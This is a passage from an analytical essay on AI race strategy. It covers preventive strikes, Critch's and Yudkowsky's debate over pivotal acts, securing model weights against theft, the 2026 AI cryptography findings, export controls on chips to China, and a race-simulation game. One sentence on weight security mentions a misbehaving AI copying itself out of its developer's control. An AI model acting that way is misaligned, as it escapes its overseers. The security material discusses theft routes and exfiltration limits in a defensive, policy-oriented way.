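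The strikes clearly damaged inspection. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it can't discuss new inspections while Trump is threatening to attack again. Some Iranian politicians want to go further. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to build nuclear weapons.

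Whether the attacks made Iran want a bomb more is less certain. US agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is keener on one than his father was, and that his father's killing intensified Iran's ambitions. But much of the evidence about his views predates the 2026 war, so the attacks can't fully explain his interest. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, published in July, adds that the agencies had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons work. Iran had, however, moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into a fortified complex under Pickaxe Mountain.

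Iran also retaliated without nuclear weapons. During the 2026 war it blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off about a fifth of the world's oil supply and caused a global energy crisis. A leader planning to act against rivals' AI projects would have to allow for this kind of damage even if those rivals had no nuclear weapons.

The uranium has a fairly close equivalent in AI, since bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. The value of a delay could be quite different, though. Six months matters little if takeoff lasts fifteen years, but a leader in a fast takeoff could use the time to pull far ahead, provided it can keep control of its own systems.

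### The harm in planning it

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. If a company plans to shut down all its competitors by force once its AI is good enough, those competitors have reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate on safety. Governments may treat the company as a threat. Critch also thought such a plan would damage trust inside the company, because employees would have to rely on one another not to misuse the power to carry it out.

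The company can do this damage even if its AI never becomes powerful enough to act. The plan can also look more justified as it makes the world worse. In the example where the loss from retaliation is 440, if frightened rivals speed up until waiting is worth 0 instead of 40, the threshold for acting falls from 90% to 82%. The company's leaders might see their rivals' haste as proof that the plan was right.

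In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes instead to change humanity's course through many acts by many people and institutions. For instance, one laboratory might demonstrate a danger, and then legislators might require licences and several governments might agree on inspections. Critch admits that involving more people makes coordination harder, but he thinks this process may be more practical and need less extreme risk-taking.

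Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would act in time. If a single careless project could kill everyone, restraining most developers won't prevent that, and each extra participant in the process could cause delay. His supporters add that a "pivotal act" is any action that enormously improves humanity's prospects, so it needn't involve force or secrecy. They are right about the definition, but his own example of destroying the world's graphics processors involves a great deal of force.

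Critch's objection is strongest in a slow takeoff, where rivals who knew about a company's plan would have years to respond. In a takeoff lasting weeks, they would have little time to respond, and Critch's process would have little time to work. But a company can't easily keep the plan in reserve for a fast takeoff, because its rivals will react as soon as they find out about it.

Yudkowsky has since given governments a larger role. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an international halt to large training runs, which states would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. He said they should accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. Public rules would answer part of Critch's objection, because every developer would know in advance what would provoke an attack and could avoid it. But they would not reduce the harm from retaliation if the illegal data centre belonged to a nuclear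 power.

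## Secrecy and hardened security

A leader can try to stay ahead without attacking its rivals by stopping them from stealing what it has built. Supporters of this strategy want AI companies to guard their model weights about as closely as governments guard nuclear secrets. Some would also keep the models' capabilities secret, which is a separate choice with very different risks.

### What a thief would get

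A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use them as freely as if the developer had published them. A criminal group would get a tool for finding software flaws, or perhaps for designing viruses. A rival government would gain even more if AI does much of the work of improving AI, because it could also use the stolen model for its own AI research. If the developer had planned to use a year's lead to slow down and test its systems, the theft might eliminate that lead.

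Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked out what it would take to prevent this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes by which attackers could reach the weights. The report then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

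| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies when the model is their top priority |

Some defences exploit the size of a model's weights, which might fill a terabyte for a large model. If the machines that hold the weights can send out only one megabyte a second, stealing them all would take about 12 days, or over three years at ten kilobytes a second. Text answers are far smaller, so a research laboratory could work within a tight limit, but a service with millions of users would need a looser one.

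The leading companies are a long way from level 5. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The ratings come from two people familiar with the matter, not from the companies. If the ratings are right, both companies can keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers, so the American lead depends partly on how hard China tries to steal their technology.

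Better protection for the weights would still leave the methods used to make them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation or pick it up from a screen. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent either. The report proposes five matching levels for protecting know-how, but it is far harder to contain than a file because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

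Strict security makes sense when rivals would struggle to reproduce a capability on their own, the capability would be dangerous if many actors had it, and the lead is long enough to be worth protecting. The first condition limits how much security can achieve, because if a rival would develop the capability independently in three months, even perfect security protects only a three-month lead.

Even where that condition fails, guarding the weights is rarely a terrible mistake. Access rules and isolated networks slow researchers down, and a rival with looser rules may gain on them. But these measures also keep the model away from criminals for a while and make it harder for a misbehaving AI to copy itself elsewhere. Keeping the model's capabilities secret is more dangerous, especially if rivals are acting mainly out of fear.

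### The view from outside

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid its long-range missile force while Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how fast it was growing. American officials couldn't see the missiles, and some expected the Soviets to have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the sites, US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then Washington had already sped up its own missile programmes, and the Soviet Union soon faced a much larger American force than it might have if it had been more open.

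An AI project could provoke the same reaction. Suppose a government moves its best laboratory into a guarded site, stops publishing results and forbids the staff to talk. It may only want to keep thieves out. But its rival loses the papers, product launches and gossip it had relied on to judge progress, and has to consider that the project may be months from superintelligence. The site adds to the suspicion because a country planning to seize a decisive advantage would first protect its computers from attack, and its defenses would look the same as those of a country that was only being careful.

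A rival may see the months before construction is finished as its last chance to act. An example with invented numbers shows how hardening can lead a rival to attack when it would otherwise have waited. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the project aims at domination, in which case it would lose 500. If it attacks, it loses 100 whatever the project's purpose, and has an 80% chance of stopping the project. Attacking now gains it 0.3 × 0.8 × 500 − 100 = 20 on average. If it can instead wait until it knows the project's purpose, and attack only when the threat is real, it gains 0.3 × (0.8 × 500 − 100) = 90 on average. So it waits, and there is a 70% chance that it never attacks.

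Now suppose that hardening will cut the attack's chance of success to 10%. A later attack would prevent an expected loss of only 50, less than the 100 the rival would lose by attacking. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, while attacking now is still worth 20. The rival's opinion of the project hasn't changed, but it now does better by attacking before it can find out whether that opinion is right. The attacks on nuclear programmes described earlier suggest that governments sometimes act on this kind of reasoning.

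The danger is greatest when a data centre is built to survive bombs. Encrypting the weights or limiting the outgoing connection doesn't protect the site from missiles, so a rival could still attack it later. A government that mainly fears theft can therefore get most of the protection it wants without building underground.

### Guarding a model without hiding its abilities

Protecting a model's weights keeps rivals from obtaining the model, but it doesn't leave them guessing about the model's capabilities unless the company hides those too. In principle, a company can keep the weights on a few isolated machines while publishing test results, the amount of computing power it uses and its rate of progress.

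Details that would convince a sceptical outsider often also help a competitor, which is why Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from METR's assessment. Outside evaluation also gives more people access, which adds to the insider risk that level 3 is supposed to protect against. Selling a model shows everyone what it can do, but it also lets rivals train on its answers.

Proving that a capability exists is much easier than proving that one doesn't. A laboratory that had learned to break a cipher could prove it by decrypting a message that outsiders had chosen, without explaining its method. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar point about testing AI results in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He writes that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys, whereas a subtle speed-up may need expert checking even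 with a formal proof. A frightened rival would want to know whether the laboratory has anything more powerful in reserve, but no demonstration could show that it doesn't. Outsiders would have to look through the laboratory's computers to establish that.

### Inspectors who see too much

Arms control faces the same difficulty. States could save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the monitoring needed to show each side is complying can also expose a state to attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they won't reach a deal, even if both would honour one.

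A simplified version, again with invented numbers, makes the condition exact. Let *t* be the share of a state's programme that inspectors can see, which is also the chance that they catch it cheating. Cheating gains *G* if they miss it and costs *L* if they don't. The state complies when *tL* is at least (1 − *t*)*G*, so

*t* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The agreement saves the state *S*, but what inspectors learn makes it more vulnerable, at a cost of *tV*. It accepts only if

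*t* ≤ *S* / *V*

With *G* = 30 and *L* = 10, inspectors must see at least 75% of the programme. If *S* = 20 and *V* = 40, the state can't let them see more than 50%, so negotiations fail. If *V* drops to 25, the state can let them see up to 80%, and an agreement becomes possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the Cold War, in the competition between the great powers from 1918 to 1939, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. These contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq, perhaps the clearest case, destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear what they might pass on. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings.

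Three contests can't establish a general law, since expecting to win may also lead states to avoid agreements. But the argument is unusually strong for AI, because inspectors would need a list of data centres, which others could use to steal model weights or choose bombing targets.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the problem is worse for technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, because inspectors have to look more closely, and for those used throughout the economy, because there is more to expose. AI has both features. The same chips in a data centre may train a chatbot in the morning and analyse submarine noise in the afternoon.

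Hardening could help here, although it alarms rivals while it is under way. A state whose weights are safe from theft and whose data centres could survive an attack has less to lose from letting inspectors in, which lowers *V*. Two countries could benefit by improving their security at the same time and telling each other what they were doing. If one finishes first, the other may see the closing window described above.

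### When openness makes a race more dangerous

More information doesn't always make rivals safer. In the Armstrong model, teams took the fewest risks when none of them knew anyone's capability. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined how much that result depends on the kind of race. States in their model also trade safety for performance, but performing better only raises a state's chance of winning. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance raises that chance greatly.

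They compare races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to the state that has them, or public. In all three, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making capabilities public has two opposite effects on safety. If states discover they are unevenly matched, the leader doesn't need to cut corners and the follower gains little by doing so. If they discover they are level, they have more reason to sacrifice safety for a small advantage. The more decisive the race, the more the second effect tends to outweigh the first.

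A small example, simpler than their model, shows both effects. Two states each have a capability of either 0 or 0.5, with equal chances, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which it subtracts from its capability. The difference between their scores determines who wins, through the formula that Roussel and colleagues used, with σ = 0.1. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and each state thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If *p* is a state's chance of winning and everything is public, the best safety level is

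*s* = σ / (1 − *p*)

Level rivals each have *p* = 0.5 and choose *s* = 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. With unequal capabilities, the stronger state wins about 80% of the time and chooses 0.49. The same method gives the other rows:

| What the states know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 61% |
| Their own capability only | 64% |
| Both capabilities, which are equal | 80% |
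| Both capabilities, which are unequal | 58% |

Finding out that the race is close raises the risk by 19 percentage points compared with knowing nothing, while finding out that it isn't close lowers the risk by only 3. Since the two discoveries are equally likely, full openness leads to an average risk of 69%, the highest of the three settings.

A state might try to get the benefit without the danger by publishing its capability only when it is far ahead. That would soon stop working, because rivals would learn to treat silence as a sign that the race was close.

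In the model behind these results, states choose once how carefully to build their own AI, and they cannot attack each other. The model therefore leaves out the danger that hidden progress will frighten a state into striking first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, companies can respond as the race goes on, and a mutual slowdown is easier to sustain when rivals see each other's progress sooner. Openness therefore looks better if states fear attack or have time to adjust, and worse if they are closely matched in a race with a single decisive finish.

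Some kinds of information should be safer to share than others. A state can announce that its safety tests found a serious fault, or describe the safeguards it uses, without revealing how far ahead it is.

### The codebreaking discoveries of 2026

Governments and companies had to make these choices in a hurry in late 2026, when AI began to find weaknesses in cryptography. Much internet encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Because a large quantum computer could break this encryption, engineers were already replacing it with "post-quantum" systems based on different mathematics.

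At first the results were public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green thought the timing could hardly be better, because public attempts to break the new schemes would show which deserved trust before everyone relied on them.

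The companies handled later findings quite differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that all three have, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

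On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses do not affect the official US post-quantum standards. The companies did not announce a pause, but they were restricting access to the findings, withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years early.

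Keeping the method secret is valuable here because banks and governments can't replace all their encryption in a month, and a published attack would help anyone with enough computing power in the meantime. Publication might also expose old secrets. Eavesdroppers who recorded encrypted messages years ago could then read them, and software updates can't protect the copies they already have.

The statement also suggests that this protection may be brief. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same, and one of Reuters' sources mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The capability would be dangerous if many people had it, which favors secrecy, but it may not be hard to reproduce, which weakens the case. Defenders should replace old encryption before whatever time they have runs out.

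The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for withholding dangerous details but continuing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She distinguishes being cautious about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery. She welcomes coordination between laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers, but doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of companies. People came to trust modern ciphers because experts tried for decades to break them and failed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument would also hold for anyone who only uses encryption.

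Under her distinction, keeping a method private for a limited time is the sensible part of the secrecy, because it gives defenders a head start. Stopping the research is more doubtful, because defenders then don't find out which other systems are weak, while a rival can keep looking. According to the same source, Anthropic has lost nearly two months to the pause, a large part of a 90-day lead.

The best argument for a pause is that the laboratories are badly protected. If a rival government can steal whatever they discover, a discovery may help attackers sooner than defenders, and nobody can steal an attack that researchers haven't yet worked out. This justifies a pause only long enough to move the work to more secure machines, because the rival will eventually do the research itself.

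Vague warnings also cause harm. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still urged businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Officials had frightened people without telling them how serious the weakness was. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

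Foreign governments have more reason to worry than investors do. The NSA protects American communications, but it is also the country's main codebreaking agency. According to Geo News, it is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give it the first look at important findings. The agency may only want to organise repairs, but Beijing could see the rules as an attempt to collect unpublished attacks and use them before anyone fixes the systems. The American government can't easily prove otherwise without revealing the attacks.

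Setting a fixed date for publishing the methods would reduce some of that suspicion. Software researchers already set such deadlines, usually 90 days, but replacing encryption takes far longer. The companies could tie the date to their own 2027 deadline and bring it forward if somebody else published first. Old recorded messages would still be at risk after that date, but they will be at risk anyway once a rival finds the same mathematics.

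## Strategies that change the conditions they were chosen for

A government that hides its AI work from a rival it believes to be hostile may make that rival more hostile. Any strategy can similarly change the strategic situation it was chosen for, and it may be the wrong choice for the new one.

Strategists disagree about how much it matters that a strategy can change the conditions it was chosen for. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, suggests planning with conditionals, such as pursuing one goal if the first scenario holds and another if the second does. That works if the scenario is a fact that a government can discover and adapt to. People who argue for racing usually take the situation as given too, since they assume a rival will race whatever anyone else does. Sullivan and Feldman, however, think American policy helps determine, at least at the margins, which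 of their eight worlds comes about.

### When the rival responds

A small influence can be enough to reverse the best choice. Suppose a leader must choose between racing and pacing, and thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will race. With invented payoffs out of 100:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races | Expected payoff if the rival ignores the choice | Expected payoff if the rival responds |
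|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70 | 40 | 55 | 46 |
| Pace | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62 |

If the rival ignores the leader's choice, racing is better by 5. The last column is based on the assumption that racing alarms the rival and raises its chance of racing to 80%, while pacing reassures it and lowers that chance to 30%. Pacing is then better by 16. Even if pacing left the chance at 50%, racing would still be worse if it raised the chance above 67%.

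The leader would find this mistake very hard to notice. If it races, it will probably discover that its rival is racing too, and against a racing rival it gets 40 by racing and only 20 by pacing. Its cross-regime regret is then zero, and its officials will say that events proved them right. But regret compares strategies within the regime that came about, so it leaves out any harm the leader did by helping to bring that regime about. To include that harm, the leader has to compare expected payoffs using separate probabilities for each strategy.

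Racing is self-fulfilling in this example because it makes the conditions that justify it more likely. A self-defeating strategy makes those conditions less likely, so it stops working sooner the harder a government pursues it. A self-stabilizing strategy preserves favorable conditions that already exist, as pacing does here if the rival was holding back from the start. A halt could be self-stabilizing if limits on chips keep secret projects easy to find, or self-defeating if unused chips and algorithms pile up until nobody can enforce the halt.

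A self-defeating strategy can still be worthwhile if it works for long enough, and a self-fulfilling one can be excellent if it produces cooperation.

### Talk, breakthroughs and published weights

Talking about a race can help to start one. Suppose a minister who wants money for AI tells parliament that a rival country will win without more funding. The rival's ministers quote the speech when they ask for money of their own, and the first minister can then point to a real foreign programme, even if neither country was racing at the start. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated both the race narrative and an actual race as dangers. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

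Belief in a race could do some of this damage even if nobody started one. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed but warned that competitors who believed in one might skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

It is harder to show that talk has had this effect. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a few talented researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. *Mainframes*, a Georgetown University study, uses rhetoric to measure whether attitudes to AI are becoming more competitive. If leaders' words both reflect and influence their plans, a rise in spending after a rise in race talk doesn't prove that the talk caused the spending. The missile gap is better evidence, because Khrushchev's boasts were false and the United States sped up its missile programmes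 anyway.

A breakthrough can also prompt a rival to start racing, even without speeches about a race. In one of Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios, superintelligence is hard to copy and China isn't racing, so the United States can pace itself. But they expect that if the United States then succeeded, China would "flip into racing mode overnight". The Soviet atomic project is a precedent. It was small during the war, but two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge and gave it enormous resources.

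A policy that depends on a relaxed rival may therefore stop working once it succeeds. A rival that is far behind and can't copy the breakthrough will take years to catch up, which gives the leader time to offer terms. If copying is easy, the leader may have only months. Either way, the leader would do better to work out its offer before the breakthrough, while the rival is still calm.

Publishing a model's weights shortens leads directly. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a second company and twelve months ahead of a third, and plans to slow down together with the second. If the second publishes its model's weights, the leader also needs the third, and anyone else who can build on that model, to agree to slow down. The third may still lack the skill and hardware to train the next generation, so part of the twelve-month lead may remain. But a company that publishes because it thinks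 leads are already too short to protect will help shorten them further.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

American export controls on AI chips are probably the best real-world test of whether a strategy can defeat itself. They are meant to lengthen the American lead, and they work because Chinese companies depend on American chips, but they also give those companies a strong reason to end that dependence. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traces this reaction to May 2019, when the United States blacklisted Huawei and many Chinese companies realised they could lose a vital chip or operating system overnight.

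An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. China gets 100 units of computing power a year, 80 from American chips and 20 from its own. Controls cut the American supply to 20. Without controls, Chinese chip output would grow by 25% a year. With them, it grows faster because local chipmakers have more customers:

| Yearly supply | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
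|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 105 | 111 | 119 | 129 |
| Controls, Chinese output grows 40% a year | 40 | 48 | 59 | 75 | 97 |
| Controls, Chinese output doubles every year | 40 | 60 | 100 | 180 | 340 |

If Chinese output doubles every year, controls reduce China's computing power for two years and increase it from the third year on. If output grows 40% a year, they reduce it until the sixth year. A government that expects the decisive period within two years should therefore favor controls at either growth rate, while one that expects takeoff to last fifteen years might regret them.

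Controls also weaken the United States' ability to threaten a cutoff later. After three years without controls, it could still cut off two-thirds of China's supply at a dangerous moment, but after three years with them, it could cut off only 11% if Chinese output had doubled every year.

Chinese companies have begun switching to Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. According to DeepSeek's figures for a two-hour period, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the model typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds. That is fast, although the system had saved work on most of this text from earlier requests. DeepSeek also published the code, so other laboratories can run their own models on Huawei's chips.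 The code supports Nvidia's chips too, which suggests that DeepSeek hasn't given up on American hardware.

Single-user speed overstates how well Huawei's Ascend chip handles many users. *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地* (2026), from the financial site 中财网, reports that the chip reaches 94% of a competing chip's speed when it serves few users, but only 33% of its total throughput for reading prompts and 42% for writing answers. DeepSeek would therefore need about two and a half to three times as many chips to do the same work, and Huawei has trouble making good ones. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory meet the intended specification, so the company sells the weaker parts in lesser versions of the chip.

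Shan and Patel still expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei needs a leading lab to prove that its chips work, so each has good reason to help the other.

All these figures concern running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one. But analysts cited in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权* (2026) expect companies to answer users' requests on Ascend chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A Chinese chip that nobody would choose for training a frontier model could therefore still speed up that training by freeing Nvidia chips for it.

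### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. BIS (2026) called the hardware "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips" in its announcement, although the same chips run ordinary chatbots. A Chinese official could easily take that phrase as evidence of an American race to superintelligence.

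Chinese laboratories expect the rule to hurt them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the new restrictions could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the outlook for Chinese developers as suddenly bleak.

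But chips are only part of Z.AI's trouble. One of the sources blames the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, or training on their models' answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut chip controls. American companies tightened their safeguards at about the same time as the government tightened chip controls, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the delay. In November, Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three to four times its size. If so, the scarcity of chips may also be pushing Chinese developers to get more out of each one.

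Controls may be working, since Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and expect to fall behind schedule. But they may also be speeding up the development of a Chinese chip industry that will make the controls useless. Both could be true at different times, as in the example above. The evidence for each comes from interested parties. A Chinese company might exaggerate its difficulties to discourage further controls, while DeepSeek and Huawei both benefit if Huawei's chips look impressive.

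The strongest evidence would come from how Chinese laboratories train their models. If one trained a frontier model mainly on Huawei chips and released it on its usual schedule, controls would have lost most of their effect. If the gaps between releases grew to a year and stayed there, while Huawei still struggled to make enough good chips, controls would be lengthening the American lead. Comparing companies that relied heavily on rented Nvidia chips with those that relied more on distillation could help separate the two causes of delay.

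It would be harder to show that controls caused the substitution, because China has had reasons to build its own chips since at least 2019. American policy has also changed. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the controls by having officials consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming they should refuse. If demand for Huawei's chips grew just as quickly after that, the controls in force were probably not the main cause. Chinese buyers may also have expected the easing not to last, and in November the United States gave them good reason to think so. Changing the rules within a year encourages buyers to look for other suppliers, even while sales are allowed.

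### Acting out the race

Several hundred people have acted out an AI race in a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. The games totaled almost 200 hours, and most had 8 to 12 players.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policies, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among technologies, all before it knows what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology is AI that could change society as much as farming did, and a team that builds it usually has to roll dice to find out whether it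 is safe.

This kind of feedback appeared in many games. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. In quite a few games, the country in second place attacked the front-runner to stop it from finishing. Fearing permanent domination, the rival sometimes attacked even when the front-runner had worked hard on safety. Teams also often stole model weights or research secrets, and a theft on the last turn could wipe out a lead built over the whole game.

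Agreements to slow down or build the final system jointly were rare, and at least one team usually cheated. Cutting off a rival's chips slowed its progress without stopping it, and made the teams trust each other less. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, mainly because of the struggle for computing power. Anyone who considers only Chinese chip production when discussing export controls would miss this danger.

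These games are weak evidence about how often such things would happen in reality. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up their own impressions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give rough frequencies for most patterns instead of counts. Players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so their idea of how Chinese leaders would behave may be quite wrong.

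Some patterns also came from the game's rules. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Governments could therefore be expected to fall behind, as they usually did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game is mainly for teaching, and they would like other teams to build and run their own versions.

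No team ever delayed deploying the final system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered a chance to wait in almost every game. This result is harder to explain by who was playing, because many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and one might have expected them to be unusually cautious. They may have taken risks because it was only a game and time was running out. Teams that paused earlier, before anyone was close to finishing, often avoided disaster.

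## How large and lasting are AI leads, and how fast is progress?

The designers of the game Intelligence Rising chose how fast AI would advance in it, but the speed of real progress is hard to measure, and so is the distance between competitors. Whether it makes sense to race, slow down from the lead or act first depends on both.

### Months behind

Recent estimates mostly put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The writer Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the American lead as stretching to nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is partly a forecast. One of Reuters' sources mentioned 90 days, at the short end of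 the range, in the dispute over codebreaking.

These are commentators' judgments. They also roughly apply to the gap between closed and open models, since strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are Chinese. The Singapore Consensus also put that gap at several months.

An American company can lose its lead over domestic rivals through setbacks they did nothing to cause. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company two months ahead could lose its whole lead this way.

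The figures also depend on whether people compare released models or the stronger ones that companies keep for their own use. If an American company held back its best model for three months and a Chinese company released its own immediately, a six-month gap between the releases would mean a nine-month gap between the models themselves.

### Six months at two speeds

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale, so a lead in index points measures how much better the leader's model is. When progress speeds up, a lead can grow in points while staying the same in months.

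An "old year" here means the amount of progress made in one year at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025. If the leader and the follower both now make two old years of progress every year, which is about the rate METR estimates for Anthropic, then a follower six months behind is one old year behind.

Then AI takes over more of the leader's research, and the leader goes four times as fast. The follower's AI takes another six months to become good enough to provide the same speedup. During those months the leader advances by four old years and the follower by one, so the gap grows from one old year to four. From then on both make eight old years of progress every year, and the follower is still six months behind.

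| | Current rate | Four times the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's present level | 6 months | 6 months |
| The gap in old years | 1 | 4 |
| Leader's capability compared with the follower's, if capability now doubles every year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| Progress the leader gives up by pausing for a month | 2 months at the old pace | 8 months at the old pace |

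The follower might not be able to speed up as much, because running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of chips. In that case the lead also grows in months. Segal similarly thinks, in *The AI Balance of Power*, that countries such as India and Japan may never catch up with the United States and China if AI starts to improve itself and still needs huge amounts of computing power.

A rival that steals the leader's model closes a gap of four years of progress at the old pace as easily as a gap of one, so a faster takeoff makes good security more valuable.

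### Counting cooling units

Chips are somewhat easier to count than capabilities. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the machines inside can use. The estimate leaves out one zone that had too few cooling towers for AI chips.

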